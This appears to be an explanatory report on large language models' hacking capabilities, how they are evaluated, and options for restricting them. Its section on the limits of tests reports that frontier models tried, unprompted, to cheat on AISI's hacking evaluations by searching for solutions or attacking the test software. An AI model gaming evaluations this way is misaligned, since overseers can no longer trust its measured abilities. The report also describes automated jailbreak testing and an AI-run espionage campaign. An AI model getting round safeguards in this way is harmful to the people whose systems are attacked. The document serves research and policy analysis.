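# Cyberattack capabilities of large language models and the question of restricting them

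## What a cyberattack involves and what it means to restrict a model

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, or to tamper with its data or operation. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity agency, has much the same definition. Until recently, the difficult parts of an attack needed skilled people. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good deal of that work. They handle computer code as well as ordinary prose, and with the right software around them they can find flaws in a program, write code that exploits those flaws and move through someone else's network. Governments and AI companies disagree about whether to restrict this ability, and about the stage of a model's development or use at which to do so.

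### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a criminal group wants money from a mid-sized haulage firm. The group first looks for a way in, largely by reading things like staff names on LinkedIn or an old support forum post in which an employee described the firm's network. It also uses automated scanners to list the programs that the firm's computers run. Many attackers scan large parts of the internet and attack whichever victims they find, rather than choosing one in advance.

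Next, the attackers need to get into the firm's systems. They may exploit a flaw in its software or trick a person, usually by phishing, which means sending messages that get the reader to give away a password or open a harmful file. Phishing was the most common way in for data breaches in 2023, according to IBM figures cited in DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a study by Maia Hamin and Stewart Scott for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

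The first account that attackers take over rarely gives them much access, so they try to gain more rights, ideally those of an administrator. With those rights they move from machine to machine until they reach valuable data or systems. Then they copy customer records, redirect payments, or encrypt the firm's files and demand a ransom. Careful intruders hide from monitoring systems throughout, and some leave themselves a way to get back in.

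Security specialists divide this sequence differently. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has four stages, while the MITRE ATT&CK framework, a catalogue of attackers' methods, has 14. Under either division, an attack can fail at any stage, so excelling at one stage does not show that a model can complete an intrusion.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its setup that lets a person do what the owner did not intend. Official definitions are often broader. For example, the one in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak security procedures. An *exploit* is the code or sequence of actions that makes use of a vulnerability. A person or a model may be able to find a vulnerability without being able to write an exploit for it. *Malware* is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer.

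A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. The NCSC reported in 2016 that zero-days could sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds. They account for only about 11 percent of data breaches in the IBM figures. Attackers usually try cheaper methods first, such as exploiting old flaws that the victim never fixed. Once a zero-day becomes public, attackers turn it into a reusable tool, sometimes within days, and anyone slow to install the fix is exposed.

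A *penetration test* is an attack that someone carries out, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. NCSC's *Advent Glossary* (2018) adds that the aim is to let the owner fix them. The tester may go through the same stages as the criminal group and use many of the same tools.

### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. If someone asks it how to check a website for a common flaw, it produces an explanation, and a person still has to do the checking. Engineers turn the model into an *agent* by giving it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and letting it work in a loop. The model writes a command, software called the *scaffold* runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model reaches its goal or runs out of time or money. The scaffold also supplies the tools,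 stores notes that the model would otherwise lose, and holds the standing instructions.

Scaffolds make it hard to measure what a model can do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that a test uses one particular scaffold and that an attacker might build a better one. Researchers therefore learn more from a success than from a failure. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concludes that policymakers should treat test results as lower bounds and leave a margin for safety.

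This report also distinguishes models by who holds their weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a model. A *closed model* runs only on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a large example. Anyone with powerful enough hardware can run a model of that size without asking permission.

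Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, are much weaker once the model's files are public. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter very easily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also warns that malicious actors can bypass filters and similar safeguards on open-weight models. A developer also cannot recall files that people all over the world have already copied.

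### Capability, uplift and harm

People who argue about restricting models often confuse three claims. *Capability* means that a model can do a task. *Uplift* means that people do the task better with the model than without it. *Harm* means that attacks cause more damage because the model exists. Researchers can establish capability by testing the model, but they have to compare people to establish uplift. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual design, in which some participants have the internet and a language model, others have only the internet, and experts rate what each group produces. Any evidence of harm would come from records of real attacks and losses.

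Phishing shows the difference between capability and uplift. By 2023 language models could write fluent phishing emails. But in two studies that DFRLab reviewed, recipients clicked on links in model-written emails less often than on links in emails written by people skilled at phishing. The models therefore gave practised fraudsters little uplift in persuasiveness. They may well have helped beginners and people writing in a foreign language, and they let anyone produce more emails in less time.

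Real uplift does not necessarily lead to more harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and did not find one. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase from 2022 to 2023. A separate industry count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the organisation behind it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away free web domains. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing the emails was probably never what held them back. The researcher Cormac Herley had earlier argued that scammers write clumsy emails on purpose, because only the most gullible people answer them. If so, scammers may not even want fluent emails.

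These figures count complaints rather than attacks, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the technology. The data also concern the models of 2023, which could draft an email but could not run an intrusion. They do show that a model can have a harmful capability without more people suffering from it, and why. Attackers must find the model cheaper, faster, easier or harder to detect than existing methods before they adopt it. The damage then depends on who adopts it and whether it enables a kind of attack that defenders have not met before.

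Some researchers estimate harm instead of waiting for records of it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the expected harm from an attack scenario with AI by the expected harm without it, using estimates from human experts and from language models that simulate experts. The paper calls this ratio "uplift", though it compares harm in the sense above. For the AI of the time, the largest estimated increase was in a phishing scenario, which doesn't fit well with the flat complaint figures. Real complaints deserve more weight than simulated judgement about the period they cover, but that period ended two years before the estimates. Both approaches are meant to measure *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what tools already available make possible.

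### Dual use

A technology is *dual-use* when it serves both attack and legitimate purposes such as defence. Much of computer security is dual-use because attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks a model for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The question could come from a criminal or from a professional hired by the network's owner, and the model often cannot distinguish between them.

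The same is true outside of code. Researchers quoted by DFRLab observe that a good phishing email and a marketing email may differ only in the sender's intention. A list of a company's employees is useful to both intruders and journalists. This overlap predates AI. In 2016, the NCSC noted that attackers were using tools designed for penetration testers.

The overlap between attack and defence is greatest in the search for flaws. It is much smaller near the end of an intrusion, since a program that encrypts a stranger's files and evades antivirus software has few legitimate uses beyond testing defences. A restriction could therefore separate harmful from legitimate use more easily for some tasks than for others. Attackers can also use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix and get everyone to install it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*,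 suggest that the immediate problem may be AI systems finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. In the long run, defenders could gain the advantage. Anderljung and Hazell mention the possibility that defenders with enough effort could leave attackers nothing to find, but this relies on the large assumption that people can write software without vulnerabilities.

### Where a restriction can act

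"Restricting AI hacking" can mean at least four things, which differ in who has to comply and in what remains of the model's hacking ability.

A restriction can apply to *training*. A developer can keep certain material out of the training data, as OpenAI did when it removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, or decline to build the model. A government can forbid the training or limit access to the computing power it needs. Filtering the data is harder for hacking than for images, because the ability to hack probably draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers.

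A restriction can apply to *release*, where the developer builds the model but limits who gets it, for instance by keeping the weights private or serving only customers it has vetted. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed this kind of restriction on Anthropic's two most advanced models, which already existed. It required Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to obtain licences before providing them to any foreign person.

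A restriction can act on a given request, so that the model refuses or a separate filter blocks the question or the answer. The model still has the underlying ability, even when developers have trained it to refuse.

A filter of this kind catches honest users too, and Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh the cost. In simplified form, they multiply three ratios:

$$\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{value per use}} \times \frac{\text{share of misuses blocked}}{\text{share of uses blocked}}$$

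If blocking a request prevents all of its harm or benefit, a product above 1 means that the filter prevents more harm than benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that about one request in a thousand is malicious, and that the filter stops 90 percent of malicious requests and 5 percent of honest ones. The filter then prevents more harm than benefit only if a single misuse does at least 56 times as much harm as a single honest use does good. That is easy to believe for a request that could help to shut down a hospital, but not for a request to explain an error message.

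Finally, the law can *punish the attacker*. Unauthorised access to computer networks is a crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Punishing attackers puts very little burden on honest users, but it happens only after the damage is done, and only if the police can identify and reach the culprit.

Of these, only limits on training, including limits on the computing power used for it, restrict development in the strict sense. A limit on release still lets the developer build the model and use it internally, although a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to pay for building it. Filters and criminal law do not restrict development. People who favour "restrictions" may therefore want very different things, and an argument for filtering requests is not necessarily an argument for banning training.

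### History: late 2022 to 2024

From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the end of 2024, attackers used language models mostly as writing and programming aids. The models were far weaker than those of 2026. In February 2024 OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, two tied to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) lists the groups' activities as translating technical papers, looking up public information, debugging and writing simple code, and drafting text that was probably for phishing. Microsoft, which investigated the groups with OpenAI, described a similar mix of research on victims and help with scripts and languages. OpenAI concluded that its models gave attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of existing non-AI tools.

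OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders at the time reached a similar one. In June 2023 the DFRLab study gave hacking puzzles to four people, three of whom had never written code, and had them use either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped the novices get working commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice its false answers. Four participants are too few to measure the effect reliably. The study also reviewed other research and found that language models did not outperform existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities, that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits, and that there was no evidence yet of a model completing several phases of an attack without human help. Woodward and Rogoyski date the change to the first largely autonomous espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. Its operators had built their own framework around a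 commercial coding agent.

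## Controlled tests: hacking exercises and simulated networks

The most direct way to find out whether a model can hack is to build a vulnerable computer system, tell the model to break in and see how far it gets. Computer security students have long trained on such exercises, and AI researchers adopted them to test models. The results measure only capability, not uplift or harm.

### Capture-the-flag exercises

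In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, the organiser hides a *flag*, a string of letters and numbers, in a deliberately weak system. A player can read the flag only by exploiting a weakness. It might sit in a file that only administrators may open, or inside a program that prints it only for someone who has worked out how the program runs. A model taking the test gets tools, a target and rules about which machines it may touch. It then works as an agent until it submits the flag or uses up its budget.

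Scoring takes no judgement, because the submitted string either matches or it doesn't. A model that does nine tenths of the work still scores zero. A model can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times and report the share of attempts that succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 such tasks, with five attempts per model at each. The software reported whether the model had solved the task but gave no hint of partial progress. This feedback is fairly realistic, since a real intruder also finds out at once whether a stolen password works.

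Those 71 tasks belong to a suite of about 95 from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Some involve reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Others involve attacking websites, breaking cryptography, or finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four tiers of tasks, based on the experience a person would need. The easiest tier suits someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security. "Apprentice" tasks require one to three years in the field, "practitioner" tasks three to ten, and "expert" tasks more than ten.

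In 2023 the best models could do apprentice-level work, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later the best models solved most of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a summary of the results that AISI published in April 2026, gives these average pass rates on expert tasks:

| Model | Developer | Expert tasks passed |
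|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview earlier that month and gave it only to selected partners. Its place just below GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of a real difference between the two models. The 70-task version of the suite that AISI uses for historical comparisons has only eight expert tasks, and at five attempts each, one extra success moves the score by 2.5 points. If the expert tier of the full suite is of a similar size, the gap between the top two models comes to about one attempt. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, had put it at 73 percent. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about a month apart, is much harder to attribute to chance.

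Newer models improve mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky run was not enough. By that measure, later models could solve more of the hacking tasks, and most of the gain came on the hardest ones. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on between 10 and 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite.

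AISI announced no expert-task scores for newer closed models on its blog between May and October 2026, so the latest figures come from Irregular, a company that tests models against security challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 percent) in a suite called FrontierCyber, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Irregular's challenges use real systems, so these scores are not comparable with AISI's, which are much higher. Anthropic's later models may have improved less. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a research group's review of the public evidence, describes Claude Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks.

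OpenAI has made a stronger claim about Astra than any CTF score could support. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" capability, a threshold in its own safety rules. By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI based its August judgement on internal tests and expert assessments, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

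### Time horizons

A pass rate depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose. A *time horizon* is more meaningful outside the test because it measures how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the model can do dependably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI gives each task a human completion time, which it got by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models and fits a curve to their success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80 percent.

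For this measurement, AISI also caps the text a model may read and write at 2.5 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per task. Under that cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. Models still fail some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that take people hours.

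In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. The difference is larger than it looks, because the growth compounds. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows over a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

A doubling time of $d = 8$ months gives about 2.8-fold growth in a year, and $d = 4.7$ gives about 5.9-fold. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower rate would lead to about 45 minutes after a year and the faster one to about 94 minutes. After two years, the slower rate gives eightfold growth and the faster one about 34-fold.

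AISI fitted the faster trend to only a few models, so it checked how much the result depended on any one of them. Leaving out a single model moved the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of between 5.3-fold and 7.6-fold a year. Others who used different tasks found similar rates. May 2026 results from METR, a non-profit that tests models on software engineering, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. Lyptus also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. AISI's horizons use a stricter success threshold, so the two are not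 directly comparable.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above both of AISI's trend lines. The suite can't show how far above, because a horizon is the task length at which a model begins to fail too often, and these two models hardly failed. Only six of the suite's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the cap. AISI left open whether the two models mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

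### Simulated networks

An intrusion requires many such tasks in sequence, so even a low failure rate compounds. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and cannot retry would complete a 32-step intrusion in about one run in five. In practice an agent can often retry a failed step, but over hours of work it also has to keep track of what it has learned, recognize when an approach is failing, and decide what to try next.

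To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, evaluators use a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in, as a real attacker would have to, through a phishing email or a flaw in an internet-facing program. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, though this estimate is much rougher than the timings for the shorter tasks.

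AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power station. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a 7-step attack. It has nonetheless proved harder than The Last Ones, so the number of steps is not a reliable measure of how difficult a range is.

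Up to early 2026, models completed parts of these attacks. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, and the results kept moving over the next few weeks:

| Model and date of the results | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
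| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 2 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over its first ten attempts. It completed all 32 in three of them, so it averaged about 18 in the other seven. Opus 4.6 usually got nearly that far, so the new model seems to have stalled in much the same region on most attempts, and to have finished when it got past it. On Cooling Tower it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

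The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement, because each version had only ten attempts and two equally good versions would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence. AISI had received a later version of the same model, and Anthropic had not announced a new one in between, so a published result can go out of date without a new release.

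AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and an attempt of that length cost about 85 dollars with Opus 4.6. No model completed The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Other researchers have had older models take over networks, using different set-ups and definitions of success. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones in AISI's April results, but ran it as a team of several agents in a scaffold built for hacking. In its best session, which took 4 hours and 11 minutes, the team gained full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered on an undefended corporate network of 30. The study counts this as conquering the network, although the agents did not find the other 17 machines. The network also contained malware and other leftovers from an earlier break-in, because military exercises often begin after the first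 breach. The easier start, looser definition of success and stronger scaffold make it hard to say how much of the result was due to Opus 4.6 itself.

### How much of a result belongs to the model

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to measure directly how much the scaffold contributes. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it, each of a different type. They also included harmless code that looks dangerous, to expose tools that only search for suspicious words. They then had a language model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, look for the flaws.

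The researchers combined the model with several other tools. Search rules picked out suspicious patterns in the code. Several copies of the model, each with its own role, read the code and cited lines as possibly flawed, and another component cleaned up their labels. A separate stage fed the program large numbers of unusual inputs, starting from examples the researchers had written by hand, while a standard tool checked for memory errors. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

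The researchers then removed the search rules, the hand-written inputs and the tidying of labels, and ran the same model on the same program. They credited it with finding a flaw if it passed either of two checks. The stricter check required an input that made the program crash at the flaw, and the model failed to produce one for any of the nine flaws. Some of its proposed inputs contained placeholder text instead of real data. The looser check required only that it cite the right line of code. It did this for two flaws and named the correct type for one of them.

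Conventional tools found most of the flaws in the full pipeline, with seven of the nine coming from the search rules and the hand-written inputs. The pipeline attributed only one flaw to the model's reading of the code, and another component had already found that flaw.

The perfect score means very little, as Riegler and colleagues admit, because they improved the pipeline over five versions while testing it on these same nine flaws. One early version also scored 100 percent, but only because it was reading the answers in source code comments. The gap between nine and zero is more informative, since tuning the rest of the pipeline can't help the model when it is tested alone.

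The experiment used a single, very small model and leaves open whether a larger one would have closed the gap alone, so it does not show that models matter less than scaffolds. AISI's results suggest that large models contribute much more themselves. AISI uses a simple scaffold, and when two models run in the same scaffold with the same budget, the difference in their scores comes from the models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that newer models made better use of a large budget than older ones with the same type of scaffold. AISI says it cannot put exact figures on how much the model and the scaffold each contribute.

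But good scaffolds help strong models too. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a study by Liu and others, in which the same model passed from 20 to 80 percent of 89 command-line tasks depending on the scaffold. Anyone who reports that a model can do something should therefore describe the scaffold and what it achieves without the model or with a weaker one. That comparison also matters for restrictions. Withholding Mythos Preview would have stopped people from repeating its run through The Last Ones in April 2026, but users of Riegler's pipeline would have lost almost nothing without its small model.

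### Tests of whether a model will write malicious code

Some widely used tests measure how often a model refuses requests for harmful programs, such as a keylogger, which secretly records what someone types. The evaluator sends the model a list of these requests and counts the refusals, without giving it a target to attack. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public collections of such requests, ranging in size from 100 to 12,662 prompts.

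These collections measure a model's willingness to comply. A model that answers with plausible code counts as having complied, whether or not the code works. The code might contain an error that stops it from running, or call a function that doesn't exist. It might work in principle but fail against a real victim, because the victim uses different software or because antivirus tools recognise it immediately. Someone has to run the code against a target to find out, as happens in a CTF. A refusal also doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

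Refusal rates from different collections of requests are not comparable, because some collections mix requests for working programs with requests for explanations, and models treat the two very differently. In an unpublished benchmark of 13 coding models, Young and Moody found that the models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful but complied much more often when asked for code on the same topic. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The same model will therefore look safer on a collection with more requests for explanations. None of the 13 collections included the usual statistic for how far graders agree on what counts as a refusal.

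Graders can get this badly wrong. In a separate experiment, Riegler and colleagues tested two older models, each with 225 automated jailbreaks, or prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The prompts sought instructions for explosives, a phishing email and help with breaking into a computer. A language model used as a judge rated 40 percent of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read every answer marked as a success and found nothing usable. The judge had often counted well-structured refusals as successes. For GPT-4o, the success rate fell only from 60.9 percent to 45.8 percent, so the judge's ratings had made two very different models look fairly similar.

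The zero for Claude depends on one person's reading, with no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders that applied a published standard put Claude's rate between 1.9 and 11.6 percent, and GPT-4o's well above it each time. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the judge was clearly counting something other than harm. Even a successful jailbreak may produce poor material. Riegler and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbroken models lost up to 92 percent of their accuracy on reasoning tasks.

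### From a practice network to a real one

CTFs and ranges avoid these problems because in them an attack either works or fails, but their targets are easier than many real ones. Experts put vulnerabilities in AISI's ranges so that an attack would be possible. Nobody watches the network, no defensive software interferes, and a model that completes 32 steps gets the same score even if its actions would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore said only that the April result showed Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had got it inside. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

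How much this matters depends on whether the attacker needs to reach a particular target. An alarm on the first attempt may end an attack on one specific bank, but a criminal gang that doesn't care which firm it robs can try another. If a model succeeds three times in ten, attacking five similar firms gives an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Many real networks are small and poorly defended, and for those the results on The Last Ones are already worrying.

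The tests also show more ability than ordinary customers can use. AISI has the developers' filters, known as classifiers, switched off for its hacking tests so that it can measure the most a model can do. A member of the public who gave the commercial product the same instructions would often be refused. The scores therefore show what someone could do after getting round the safeguards, or with a model that has none. On AISI's tests, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones in mid-2026.

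Cheating is another reason for caution. AISI defines it as taking a shortcut that the task did not permit, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried this at least some of the time, without any prompting. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI regards these figures as minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. A successful cheat would look like a captured flag, so AISI staff read the transcripts before they publish a score, and they know of no case that got past them. However, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

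Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are, most importantly the cap on tokens. Like most evaluators, AISI had long assumed that a model that didn't solve a task fairly soon never would. That stopped being true of the best models on hacking tasks around November 2025. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on the CTF tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million limit. An average attempt cost around 10 dollars and the most expensive less than 60, which a criminal could easily afford.

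The token cap distorts the time horizon most, because longer tasks need more tokens and a tight budget cuts off the tasks that would show a long horizon. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate calls for caution, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the higher budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 4.7-month doubling time is therefore partly a product of the cap, which AISI chose to keep its results comparable over time.

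By mid-2026 the older tests mostly no longer distinguished between the best models. AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to be of much use, and is building new ones with active monitoring and a simulated response to intruders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defender is an AI agent running on the same model as the attacker. FrontierCyber can still measure improvement, since Astra left 140 of its 226 challenges unsolved.

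## Trials that measure how much a model helps a person

To measure uplift, or how much a model helps a person, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because its usefulness depends on the user. A model that solves capture-the-flag challenges on its own may be of little use to a would-be criminal who doesn't know what to ask it, but a great help to someone who lacks only one piece of an attack.

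It is hard to find similar groups of people to compare with and without AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest of 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI use was associated with large productivity gains among experienced teams and worse results among less-skilled ones. But Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI. The experienced teams that set up agents may have been the keenest ones, and the beginners who did so may have been those who expected to struggle. The contest data cannot separate these explanations from an effect of the AI.

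A randomised trial gives the model to some participants at random, so skill, patience and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference in results chance is likely to produce. If the group with the model does better by more than that, the model is the likely cause.

### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

The largest such trial of hacking comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation that AISI commissioned to study attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI tools. The models, which participants used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and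 Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each a sequence of questions leading to a complete operation, and gave participants eight hours. It grouped participants by skill level, from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in security.

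On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant.

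The speed figures are also weak because they cover only people who finished. If AI access helped some weaker novices finish, the finishers in the two groups were no longer alike, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI taught people some basics or encouraged them enough to keep going, but did not improve their work evenly throughout. If that is right, chatbots of 2025 were more effective at getting inexperienced people started than at helping them become capable intruders.

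The models' safeguards were on, unlike in AISI's own tests, so the trial measured what people gain from a commercial product rather than from the models' full ability. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those, or about a fifth of the AI group, had to follow up three or more times.

### What an insignificant result means

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. A trial with too few people can fail to find a significant difference even if the model made one, so a result that isn't significant does not show that the model had no effect.

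As an illustration with invented success rates, suppose that 30 percent of people truly succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, and that a trial has 78 people in each group, about as many as RAND had. The typical chance error in the measured difference, known as the standard error, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{78} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{78}} \approx 0.076$$

or 7.6 percentage points. To count as significant, the measured difference has to be about twice that, or 15 points. A trial of this size would therefore detect the real 10-point improvement only about a quarter of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group.

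Novices made up only part of RAND's sample, so the estimates for them are even less certain. Suppose, again for illustration, that there were 40 novices in each group and that 20 percent succeeded without AI and 38 percent with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for that 18-point difference, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, would run from just below zero to nearly 40 points, so the result would be compatible with AI giving no help or a great deal of it. The contrast between novices and technical participants is weaker evidence than either group's figure because it combines the errors of both.

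The near-total failure on the harder chains is more informative. If none of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, we could be fairly confident that the true success rate for such people was below 4 percent. RAND's trial is therefore decent evidence that people of this kind, with a 2025 chatbot and eight hours, could not complete the harder chains, but poor evidence that the chatbots gave no help on easier ones. If only completion counts, the trial also can't show whether AI got people closer to finishing the hard chains.

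### Trials that give credit for partial progress

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues counted completed steps instead of completed attacks. Script kiddies are attackers with little skill who run tools that others have written. In the trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code from a mid-2025 language model or with only the internet. People with the code got about 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

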